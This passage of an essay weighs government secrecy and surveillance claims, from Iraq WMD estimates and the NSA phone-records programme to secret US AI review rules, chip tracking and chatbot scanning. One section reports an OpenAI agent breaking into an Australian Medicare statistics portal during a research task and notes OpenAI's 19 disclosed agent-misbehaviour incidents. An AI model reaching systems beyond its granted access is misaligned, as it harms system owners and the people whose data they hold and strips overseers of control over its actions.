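In *Selling the Market Short?* (2005), Krebs and Kaufmann disagreed about which of these reasons mattered most. Ronald Krebs thought the attacks, rather than the powers of the presidency, explained the result. He argued, in passages quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (2005), that frightened Americans cared more about what was possible than about what was probable, so opponents of the war had no argument that could win.

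If Krebs is right, publishing the dissents would have made little difference. Someone who thinks a 1% chance of a nuclear attack justifies a war will still support it after learning that the chance is 5% rather than 50%. They might have cared more about evidence on the war itself. Kaufmann mentions that officials promised a short, cheap occupation and hardly anyone challenged them.

Daniel Nexon, the political scientist who wrote the Duck of Minerva post, finds Krebs's central argument fairly persuasive but sees a danger of circular reasoning, because the opposition's failure doesn't prove that it had to fail. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007), an article in the journal Security Studies, rejects both explanations, partly because the war's opponents had already fallen silent in early 2002, before the administration's public campaign began that summer.

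People outside the United States mostly rejected the case for war on the same public evidence. That fits both theories, since they had not been attacked and had no special reason to trust an American president. Publishing the dissents in October 2002 would have been a better test. A president can dismiss foreign inspectors more easily than he can dismiss his own Energy Department, so the dissents might have changed some votes in Congress, though probably not enough to stop the war.

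Later corrections seem to have less effect. In early 2004, a year after the invasion, 57% of Americans still believed that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction.

### How late the corrections came

Insiders had evidence against each of these estimates long before outsiders could check it.

| Estimate | When insiders had contrary evidence | When outsiders could check | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
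| Missile gap | September 1961, from satellite photographs | 1995, when the government released the photographs | 33 years |
| Team B | Early 1984, when the bomber forecast had failed | 1992, when the CIA released the report | 8 years |
| Iraq, the main dissents | October 2002 | July 2003 | 9 months |
| Iraq, most of the estimate | October 2002 | Early 2015 | 12 years |

The public sometimes heard a correction long before it could check it. In October 1961 Deputy Defence Secretary Roswell Gilpatric announced that America was well ahead of the Soviet Union. He was right, but people had to take his word for it, and officials had also vouched for years for a missile gap in the Soviets' favour. The CIA released many of its files on the dispute only in 2011.

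Officials also kept parts of the Iraq estimate secret when there was no longer much reason to. The National Security Archive (2004), a group that collects government records, asked the CIA for the estimate and in June 2004 received 93 pages, only 14 of them with any text. Apart from title pages and lists of names, all of that text had been public since July 2003. According to news accounts the group cites, the CIA first proposed cutting half the text of the Senate report. After a month of argument, it settled for 16%.

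Nine months is quick for declassifying a secret estimate, but the Iraq dissents still came out four months after the invasion. A correction is of little use after the decision, and with AI there is less time. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of tasks AI can complete grows almost sixfold in nine months.

### The framework nobody outside may read

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary framework under which federal agencies review advanced AI models before release. According to court filings by Protect Democracy (2026), a non-profit suing the administration, the agencies use classified tests to decide which models the framework covers.

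The White House finished its AI framework around the start of August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see it. These include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text and the legal basis, and sued on September 1. The government first sent 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) complained in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government refused on October 30 to release anything from the 30 most important records, despite a September agreement.

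The government had to list the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes them. The framework is seven pages long. Another seven pages are a draft executive order, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority. The remaining 46 pages are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The government's reasons for withholding the records include national security, confidential business information and legal privilege. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether these reasons are valid.

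Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A company that knew the exact test questions could train a model to fail them, and the partner names come from companies' confidential customer lists. It is much harder to believe that nothing in the seven-page framework is safe to publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* compares the situation with banking, where outside auditors know how the regulator defines a violation. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework.

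Under secret rules, officials could exaggerate a model's danger to gain control over its maker, or overlook a danger to help a company they like, and outsiders would hear nothing in either case. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, accuses the administration of having retaliated against AI companies before. Allen works for the group that is suing, but secret rules would raise the same worry under any government.

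Outsiders can infer little from a government decision alone. For example, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and that the models returned on July 1. Perhaps the models were dangerous and Anthropic fixed them in those 19 days, or officials had overestimated the danger, or the dispute was mostly about something else. To tell which is true, outsiders would need to see the evidence on which the department acted.

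### Ninety-seven days

In the early hours of June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using nearly 100 pages of messages that the government released in November.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of "billions" of training and test runs. On September 10 it emailed an inbox for tips from the public at Services Australia, the responsible agency. Staff read the email a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and the press was reporting it by September 24.

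The public learned of the breach after 97 days. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed it. For at least 29, OpenAI knew but hadn't told Australia, and the government was responsible for about two weeks of the delay. A law requiring companies to report promptly would have shortened only the 29 days. OpenAI would have had to watch its agents more closely to shorten the 54.

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating first. It has since said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned the breach when they met earlier in September. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company sent its chief strategy officer, not Altman, to a parliamentary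 inquiry in Sydney on October 6, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). These admissions are embarrassing, so they are good evidence that the incidents happened. But OpenAI searched its own records and decided what to publish, so the 19 cases could be nearly all of the incidents or a small fraction of them.

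### What is worth keeping secret

Governments and companies have good reasons for some secrecy. Publishing a working cyberattack or a recipe for a virus as evidence of a threat would help the people who pose it. Naming a spy could get the spy killed. If the Soviet Union had known exactly what American satellites could photograph, it could have hidden its missiles better. Companies also spend heavily on training methods that a rival could copy from a detailed report.

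These reasons mostly justify hiding how somebody knows a thing, or how to do it. They seldom justify hiding how confident the writer is. The words "we have little specific information" identified no source in Iraq. Publishing them might have shown Hussein that his secrets were safe, and some admissions of ignorance do help an enemy. But that risk has to be weighed against the harm of letting Congress and the public decide on a war without knowing how weak the evidence was.

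Anthropic's redactions to METR's October 2026 assessment raise a similar problem. The risk of helping other developers may be a fair reason to remove a training method, but it is a weaker reason to remove a rough measure of how much faster research has become if the public is supposed to act on that measure.

### Ways to check a secret

Publishing dissents alongside the estimate carries the least risk, because an agency can usually state its disagreement without revealing its sources, as the July 2003 release showed. In December 2007 the American agencies published their main judgements on Iran's nuclear programme, gave a confidence level for each, and explained what the levels meant. An AI company could do the same, and say whether anyone on its safety team disagreed with the conclusion.

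When somebody has to cut a passage, readers should at least learn what kind of thing is missing. Under freedom of information law, the public learns this much even when it learns nothing else, which is why outsiders know that the White House's framework is seven pages long. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, has a similar rule for AI companies. They may redact the safety documents that the act requires them to publish, but they must describe and justify the cuts as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

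Every secret should also have a review date. A 2009 executive order made most American secrets public automatically after 25 years, with exceptions, and banned officials from classifying information to hide mistakes or avoid embarrassment. Twenty-five years is far too long for AI. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. A similar period would suit many AI records. For example, there is little reason to keep a test secret once every new model passes it.

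A government can let outsiders with security clearance read material that has to stay secret longer. This works only if they read it and can say what they think. Members of Congress could see the full Iraq estimate before they voted, but the Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. Those who did could not discuss the secret parts in public. A cleared reader of AI test results should therefore have the right to publish a short verdict, such as "the evidence is weaker than the announcement suggests", without giving the details.

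Incident-reporting laws are newer, and they cover less than they seem to. Under the California act, a developer has 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. But California's definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare breach probably wouldn't have counted, and even if it had, California's law wouldn't have sent the report to the Australian government. European Union law requires makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Australia's government plans an AI safety law for 2027. A better rule would give developers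 a few days to tell the owner of any system their model breaks into, even if nobody was hurt.

Employees often know first when a company's public claims don't match its evidence. The California act bans companies from punishing staff who report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, not to a newspaper. An engineer who builds models and sees something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower laws.

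The act also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. On its face, the ban covers exaggeration as well as reassurance. A safety researcher who knew the company had invented a danger to win a contract could report it with the same protection as one who knew the company had hidden a danger.

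## How can the public tell whether surveillance answers the threat?

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. The documents showed that the NSA was collecting records of nearly all the calls handled by certain American telephone companies. Each record included the two phone numbers and the time and length of the call, but not what anyone said. To justify the collection, the government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a law Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

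Terrorism was a real danger. Terrorists had tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 and a car in Times Square the following May. But the existence of that danger did not establish whether collecting almost everyone's phone records helped to stop such attacks.

### From 54 plots to one

The NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told a House hearing that June that two programmes had helped to stop more than 50 plots, according to ABC11's *NSA programs foiled 50+ terrorist plots*. One was the phone records programme, and the other, under a different law, collected the messages of foreigners abroad. Because Alexander gave one total for both, nobody outside could tell how much the phone records had contributed.

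Senator Patrick Leahy, who had read the classified list, challenged the total of 54 cases at a hearing on July 31. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Strengthening Privacy Rights and National Security* (2014), the NSA's deputy director, John Inglis, says that 13 of the cases were connected to the United States and that phone records contributed to 12 of those. Leahy asked how many plots would have gone ahead without the phone records. Inglis offered one case that "comes close", that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab.

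At a second hearing in October, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Continued Oversight of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2018), Alexander agreed that the 54 cases were not all plots. He thought Inglis had named two cases that depended on the phone records, but Inglis had named only Moalin's in the July exchange with Leahy.

The officials had a real basis for the figure of 54, which counted the cases where either programme had helped, but the public took it as the number of attacks the phone records had stopped. Sean Joyce of the FBI defended the smaller contributions by comparing the programme to a baseball player who hits singles every day. That defence is fair if investigators would not have got the same help from other sources.

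### Twelve cases, one at a time

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency whose five members come from both parties, investigated whether the phone programme answered the threat. The 9/11 Commission recommended such a board in 2004, but the PCLOB did not have all its members until May 2013, days before the first leaks appeared. The phone programme had therefore run for more than eleven years, the last seven under Section 215, before the Board could audit it.

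In *Statement of David Medine* (2014), the Board's chairman says its members received classified briefings, read secret court opinions and watched a demonstration of the system at the NSA. He says the agencies could correct facts in the draft, but nobody outside the Board reviewed the substance of its conclusions.

For each of the 12 cases, the Board asked what the phone records had added and whether investigators could have got the same information by requesting particular suspects' records. It sorted the benefits as follows, counting some cases more than once.

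| Possible benefit | Cases |
|---|---|
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Ranking leads quickly in an emergency | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

Joyce's main example had been Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA found him by intercepting emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, and FBI agents followed him from Colorado to New York. The phone records supplied a new number for one of his accomplices, Adis Medunjanin. But the FBI already knew about Medunjanin and did not arrest him until the following January, so getting the number quickly made no visible difference.

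Moalin's case was stronger, because the phone records did prompt the FBI to investigate him. But the NSA had started from a Somali number it was already watching, and it could have asked the phone companies only for calls to and from that number. In 2020 a federal appeals court that had also seen the classified record found that the phone records had not been necessary to justify the wiretap on Moalin, and that any contrary impression officials had given the public was wrong.

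The Board concluded that the programme had not made a concrete difference to the outcome of any investigation into a threat to the United States. It also found, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, and recommended ending it. According to Free Government Information, the White House disagreed with the legal finding. Some critics understated the programme's value. EFF, a digital rights group that was suing over the programme, wrote that it "does nothing to keep America safe", although the Board had found that it had minimal value.

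### Is an unused alarm worthless?

The two dissenting members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, accepted ten of the Board's twelve recommendations, including tighter limits on the programme, but opposed shutting it down. Brand thought the programme's main benefit was immediate access to the records in an emergency, which might not matter until the next large plot. Cook objected to judging the programme mainly by the attacks it prevented, since it also helped investigators check other intelligence and focus on the right people.

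Brand had a point about the statistics, because a programme that stopped one attack every three years on average would still have about a 10% chance of stopping none in seven years. The Board's case-by-case review is therefore better evidence than the lack of successes. It showed that narrower requests could have achieved nearly all the same results, and the Board added that the programme had given no advance notice of the subway, airliner or Times Square plots.

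Brand also thought that the programme might have prevented the September 11 attacks. One of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in 2000, and the NSA had listened to the calls without knowing where they came from. But the NSA knew the Yemeni number, so the government could have asked American phone companies who was calling it without collecting everyone else's records. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had an American visa but did not tell the FBI.

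James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, proposed a "peace of mind metric". After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, for example, officials used the NSA's phone records to check whether the bombers had accomplices planning an attack in New York. Ruling out a second attack is valuable, but a search is less reassuring the fewer calls it covers. In February 2014 the Washington Post reported that the NSA was collecting less than 30% of American call records, largely because it was missing mobile calls. If a suspect and his contacts all used companies outside the programme, a search would miss all their calls. The missile analysts faced the same problem in 1961 with launch sites that nobody had photographed.

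Officials also made the loss of privacy sound small. According to WRVO (2013), they said they had looked at people's phone records fewer than 300 times in the previous year. But each search could extend to a number's contacts, their contacts, and those people's contacts. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach more than a million numbers. Cook replied that analysts actually looked at the records of fewer than one person in a million. Both figures matter because people may stop phoning a journalist or a lawyer if the government keeps a record of the call, even if nobody reads it.

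### The $100 million successor

Section 215 was due to expire in June 2015, so Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the phone companies and let the NSA request those within two steps of an approved target. The new programme was much narrower, but it still collected 434 million records from 11 targets in 2018, according to FCW. According to the PCLOB report on the programme, this total includes duplicates, and the records covered more than 19 million phone numbers. That is an average of about 1.7 million numbers per target.

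The Board published that report in February 2020. The programme had produced 15 intelligence reports in about three years. According to the Board, the FBI said that only two of them contained information it didn't already have. Setzer (2020) writes in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail* that one led the FBI to vet somebody and take no further action, while the other led it to open a foreign intelligence investigation, the only significant one to come from the programme.

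The programme cost more than $100 million over those three years, according to the PCLOB. That is at least $6.7 million for each report, or $50 million for each one that gave the FBI new information. The second figure is more useful because the FBI could have done without the other 13 reports. An investigation that stopped a massacre could still be worth $100 million, but nothing the Board made public suggests that this one did.

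The NSA also kept receiving records it should not have had. In 2018 it deleted everything it had collected under the new law because it could not separate these records from the rest, and it suspended the programme early in 2019. Officials then asked Congress to renew the power permanently, arguing that it might be useful later. Congress let it expire in March 2020. *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein* notes that the NSA had already decommissioned the equipment by then.

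### The FBI counts its phones

An agency can also inflate the need for a power by miscounting. In January 2018 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that in the previous year the bureau had been unable to open 7,775 phones and other devices it had legal authority to search. The FBI had cited this problem for years to argue that technology companies should give investigators a way into encrypted devices.

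That May, the Washington Post reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000, with one internal estimate of about 1,200. The FBI had drawn on three databases and counted some phones more than once. It blamed programming errors, and there is no good evidence that it miscounted on purpose. But nobody had checked for duplicates while the FBI was using the figure to support its case. Even 1,200 locked phones could hide evidence of serious crimes, so the problem was real, though probably about a sixth as large as the public had been told.

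These cases suggest what to ask about any new kind of monitoring:

- What did it find that a narrower measure would have missed?
- Who counted the successes, and could anyone without a stake check the count?
- When does the authority expire?

An expiry date achieves little by itself. Congress renewed Section 215 several times, the last time in 2011, before most Americans knew that the government was using it to collect phone records in bulk. An expiry date is more useful when legislators and the public can read an audit before the renewal vote.

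Auditors also need some protection from the government they audit. In January 2025 President Trump removed the Board's three Democratic members, which left too few members to issue a new report like those of 2014 and 2020.

### Monitoring in the name of AI safety

People worried about AI have proposed several kinds of monitoring, and companies have already adopted some. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) includes many of these proposals. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI at the time, which sold data to AI developers. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips rather like enriched uranium.

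| Measure | Stated danger | Data collected | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Smugglers supply terrorists or hostile states | Each chip's owner and rough location | The US requires licences to export advanced chips to China and some other countries; Congress has considered making chips report their location |
| Inspecting data centres | Someone secretly trains a dangerous model | Chip inventories, camera footage, perhaps the code being run | US officials can check on exported chips; no federal law sets up general inspections of AI training |
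| Identifying cloud customers | People rent chips they are not allowed to buy | Names, addresses, payment details, perhaps the size of a job | The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when the administration changed |
| Scanning conversations | A user plans violence or tries to build a weapon | What people write to a chatbot, and their account details | Mostly company policy; US law lets providers volunteer messages to the police in an emergency |

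The first two measures monitor equipment owned mostly by large companies. Identifying customers can affect a few hundred firms or millions of people, depending on the rule. Scanning conversations affects everyone who uses a chatbot.

### Watching the chips

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a thousandth of a second. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within two thousandths of a second, it is at most about 200 kilometres away, because the signal must travel both ways. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner, so a quick answer is good evidence of location, provided nobody has copied the secret key that identifies the chip. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this method to locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to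 identify the country.

A chip's location report reveals very little about any individual. The stronger objection is about security, especially since Hendrycks and colleagues also want chips to switch themselves off if they move to the wrong place or lose their authorisation. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that a built-in "kill switch" would give hackers a way to attack the chips, and China had already questioned the company about possible back doors. One reply is to require the location report without the shut-off. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install.

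Nobody knows how much chip smuggling there is, so it is hard to say how much of it location reports would catch. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Prosecutors have found some large cases through ordinary investigations. A fair test of tracking would count the missing chips that location reports revealed before customs records, site visits or informants did. The 2018 law behind American export controls has no expiry date, so Congress would have to add one to any tracking requirement to be sure of reviewing the results.

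### Looking inside data centres

Site visits can confirm that a company still has the chips it bought. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding cameras that reveal whether anyone has tampered with them, like those nuclear inspectors use, and using satellite pictures to find undeclared data centres. None of these methods shows what the chips are doing. To learn that, an inspector would have to see some of the code and commands, which could expose trade secrets and customers' private data.

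Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI inspector, though they call the idea speculative. It would examine the code on site and report only whether the company was keeping to the agreed limits. The company could then wipe the inspector's memory to protect its trade secrets, which it couldn't do with a human inspector. The company and the government would both have to trust the inspector, and a rival could try to corrupt it.

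The paper's account of how to make countries accept inspections is more worrying. It argues that states will threaten to sabotage any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance, and that these threats will give them the leverage to demand access. A false alarm could then lead to a cyberattack on a data centre, or even a missile strike. Inspectors would need to be very reliable before anyone acted on their findings, even if the inspections barely affected ordinary people's privacy.

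### Who is renting the computers?

A buyer who can't get chips may be able to rent them over the internet. A rule proposed in 2024 would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let the Commerce Department apply export controls to chips used remotely.

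The 2024 proposal would have required cloud companies to check the identities of foreign customers, whatever the size of their accounts. The idea isn't radical, since banks already check their customers' identities. But cloud companies also host small websites, including those of dissidents and journalists who may have good reasons to hide their names.

A narrower rule could cover only customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. California's AI safety law covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 calculations. If an Nvidia H100 chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, reaching that threshold takes about 29,000 chips running for 100 days, so the rule would not affect someone renting a server for a blog. The threshold would have to fall as smaller models became dangerous, and some customers would split a job between several cloud companies or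 hide behind shell companies. Regulators could require cloud companies to compare very large orders without collecting every customer's passport.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want identity checks for some people who use AI models, such as virologists who need help with dangerous pathogens. This could increase privacy for everyone else if it let a company check a few thousand specialists instead of treating every question about viruses as suspicious. It would reduce privacy if the company demanded identification from all its users.

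### Should a chatbot call the police?

OpenAI said in August 2025 that when users seemed to be planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to human reviewers. If the reviewers saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company might tell the police. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. Staff had debated whether to tell the police, but the company decided the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan. After the killings, OpenAI loosened its criteria for contacting the police and said it would have reported the account under the new criteria.

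This is strong evidence that scanning can find dangerous people. But the system had already picked out the account, and the decision afterwards failed, so this doesn't show that OpenAI needed to scan more. Outsiders also can't judge that decision without knowing how many other users had written similar things and hurt nobody.

Because real attackers are so rare, even an accurate scanner can flag far more innocent people than attackers. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning a serious attack. A scanner that catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 990 attackers and about a million innocent people. If human reviewers then keep 90% of the flagged attackers and dismiss 99% of the innocent people, they would send the police 891 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. The police would visit about 11 innocent people for every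 attacker, and reviewers would have read the private conversations of about a million innocent people.

Some people would think this worthwhile to stop 891 attacks. But these figures are optimistic, since real systems may be less accurate and the police won't stop every attacker they visit. The same error rate does much less harm when inspectors check data centres. If they check 200 with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, they will probably wrongly suspect none, and even a 5% rate would mean revisiting only about ten. The owners are also large companies with lawyers, so they can contest a mistake more easily than a teenager can.

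The privacy objection also applies to people who are never flagged. Someone with violent thoughts may stop discussing them with a chatbot that had been urging the person to get help, and a novelist may avoid researching a murder for a book. One reply is that therapists in many places also have to report serious threats, and people still see them. But a therapist usually knows the patient, and the law limits what they may disclose.

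AI companies could do much of what the Board did with the phone records. They could publish how many conversations the scanner flagged, how many people the reviewers read about, and how many cases they referred to the police. Independent auditors with access to a sample could ask the police how often a referral revealed a danger the police didn't already know about. Company policies don't expire, and no legislature votes on them, so a company should at least promise to narrow the scanning if the audit finds little benefit.

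### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

Nick Bostrom made the most far-reaching argument for surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one day humanity may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that atomic bombs had turned out to be easy to make at home. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, that would be about 8,000 people today, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

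Bostrom argues that a society in that position might survive only by watching everybody. He describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. If the cost fell to about $140 a person each year, watching the whole world would cost roughly $1.1 trillion a year. Bostrom does not recommend building this now, and he acknowledges that surveillance on this scale could support a tyranny, which might itself be a catastrophe.

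The argument for mass surveillance holds if a dangerous technology is cheap to make, deadly and impossible to defend against. It is much weaker if making the technology requires scarce materials or equipment. Governments have controlled nuclear weapons largely by tracking uranium and plutonium, which doesn't require watching everyone at home. Training a frontier AI model still takes tens of thousands of chips, so for now governments can track the chips without monitoring most people.

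This could change once someone publishes a dangerous model that runs on an ordinary computer. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want countries to agree not to release models with the skills of an expert virologist. If such a model got out anyway, governments could monitor the companies that make DNA to order, which are far fewer than laptop owners. These controls might also fail, but Bostrom's argument supports mass surveillance only if they do.

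Supporters of mass surveillance also have to show that it would work. They can't assume that AI would recognise nearly every attacker, since the NSA's collection of a whole country's phone records helped to identify only one unknown suspect in seven years. Modern AI could get far more out of recordings than the NSA got out of call records, so a new system wouldn't necessarily fail too. But that ability would also make the system more dangerous if the wrong people controlled it.

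Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, wrote *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a personal essay about the company's contract with the Pentagon. He thinks AI companies should track mass surveillance as a major risk, as they do biological weapons. The contract forbids using OpenAI's models for domestic mass surveillance, and Barak hopes the company can detect it because it would take a huge number of requests. One commenter doubted this, since each request could look like ordinary data analysis, and OpenAI might not be able to keep the conversations for review.

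Bostrom thinks a society might need to prepare surveillance before the dangerous invention appears, because afterwards there may be no time. That makes it hard to set an expiry date for the surveillance, since a lack of attacks could mean that the invention hasn't come yet. Leaks also matter more, because the public might otherwise never learn how officials were using the system. Barak warns that AI agents doing the work of a government office would not leak, blow the whistle or refuse an illegal order. The Board studied the phone records because senators who had learned about them from Snowden asked it to. A system run mostly by AI might have no such leaker, so it would need auditors with full access from the day it started.

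## What happens when a real threat is played down?

In October 1964, three years after satellite photographs ended the missile gap, the same American agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970. It had 1,371. The agencies made much the same mistake several years running, as figures from Garthoff show:

| Date of estimate | Forecast | Actual number |
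|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The last two forecasts might have been even further off if an arms agreement had not capped the Soviet force in 1972. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, the agencies underestimated the force by about as many launchers as they had overestimated it in the previous decade. But the underestimate was much smaller in proportion. The 1957 forecast was 125 times too high, while the real force in 1970 was about twice the top of the range forecast in 1964.

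### The missiles Moscow was not supposed to want

The analysts counted existing missiles accurately. In 1964 they estimated that the Soviet force had about 200 launchers, and the true number was about 209. But satellites could photograph a silo only after digging had begun, so the analysts had to forecast the size of the force in 1970 by guessing what Soviet leaders would want, as they had in the 1950s.

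This time U.S. intelligence analysts guessed that the Soviet Union would want only a small missile force. The October 1964 *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the State Department, said Soviet leaders evidently thought a force "in the hundreds of launchers" was enough to deter an American attack. The analysts did not believe the Soviets would try to match the American total, because the United States would notice and build more, and the Soviet economy was under strain. Recent evidence seemed to support this view, since the Soviets had stopped deploying one generation of missiles and had barely begun on the next.

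Garthoff accepts that a few hundred well-protected missiles could deter an attack, but he finds the forecast "difficult to understand". The United States also mainly wanted to deter an attack, and it was deploying more than 1,000 missiles.

The analysts even identified how they might be wrong, but they still set the top of their range, 700 launchers, far too low. They wrote that the Soviets would reach that number only if they began deploying a new, small missile rapidly in about 1967. The Soviets did deploy a small missile, the SS-11, and eventually had 1,030 launchers for it alone.

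They were also unlucky, because Khrushchev fell from power six days after the date on the estimate, and his successors spent more on both missiles and conventional forces. But the agencies had time to allow for this in 1965 and 1966, and their forecasts were still too low.

Air Force intelligence dissented, forecasting 600 to 900. So even the service with the most to gain from a large Soviet force underestimated it, and an outsider who believed the most alarming agency would still have been surprised.

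The agencies could also overestimate one threat while underestimating another. In February 1960, they expected the Soviets to have at least 140 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but the Soviets had only four that year. The agencies also expected 250 launchers for the shorter-range missiles that threatened Europe, and the Soviets eventually built 709. Garthoff argues that American analysts assumed Moscow shared their preoccupation with intercontinental weapons.

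### Were the analysts embarrassed?

Team B later blamed the low estimates mainly on mirror-imaging, the assumption that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. It also suspected that analysts had played down the Soviet build-up to protect détente and arms talks. These passages are reprinted in *From the Archives* (2025), a document collection published by the defence think tank NIPP.

Mirror-imaging explains only part of the error. The analysts assumed Moscow shared the American theory of deterrence, but if they had also assumed it would buy as many missiles as the Americans did, they would have forecast at least 1,000. The arms talks can't explain the 1964 forecast, because they began in 1969. A low figure suited Defence Secretary Robert McNamara, who was holding the main American missile force at 1,000 although the Air Force wanted more. In April 1965 he said publicly that the Soviets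 had decided they had "lost the quantitative race". He had a motive to welcome the estimate, but that isn't evidence that he shaped it.

Embarrassment over the missile gap may have contributed. Analysts who had forecast 500 Soviet missiles and found four had good reason to avoid another false alarm. In November 1968, Howard Stoertz of the CIA was still preparing a paper on the gap that the director might use with the incoming Nixon administration. Stoertz wrote that the agencies had kept an accurate picture of "current and near-term" Soviet strength since 1961. This was true, but he did not say the same of the longer-range forecasts.

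The timing counts against this explanation. In 1961 and 1962, soon after the embarrassment, the agencies' forecasts were still slightly too high. The forecasts that were too low came after Soviet deployment paused. In the same years, the agencies kept raising their figure for the medium-range missiles, and by 1963 it was right.

The evidence doesn't settle whether embarrassment over the missile gap led analysts to lower their estimates. Minutes showing that someone argued for a lower number because of the gap would help, but analysts may have felt embarrassed without saying so.

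The low forecasts did limited military harm, because America was putting several warheads on each missile and in 1980 still had about 9,200 warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000. The forecasts did more harm to the agencies' credibility, which helped the people who wanted a Team B.

### Anthrax and tainted meat

Satellites did eventually reveal the missiles, because silos are large and have to stay where they are. Germ weapons are much easier to hide.

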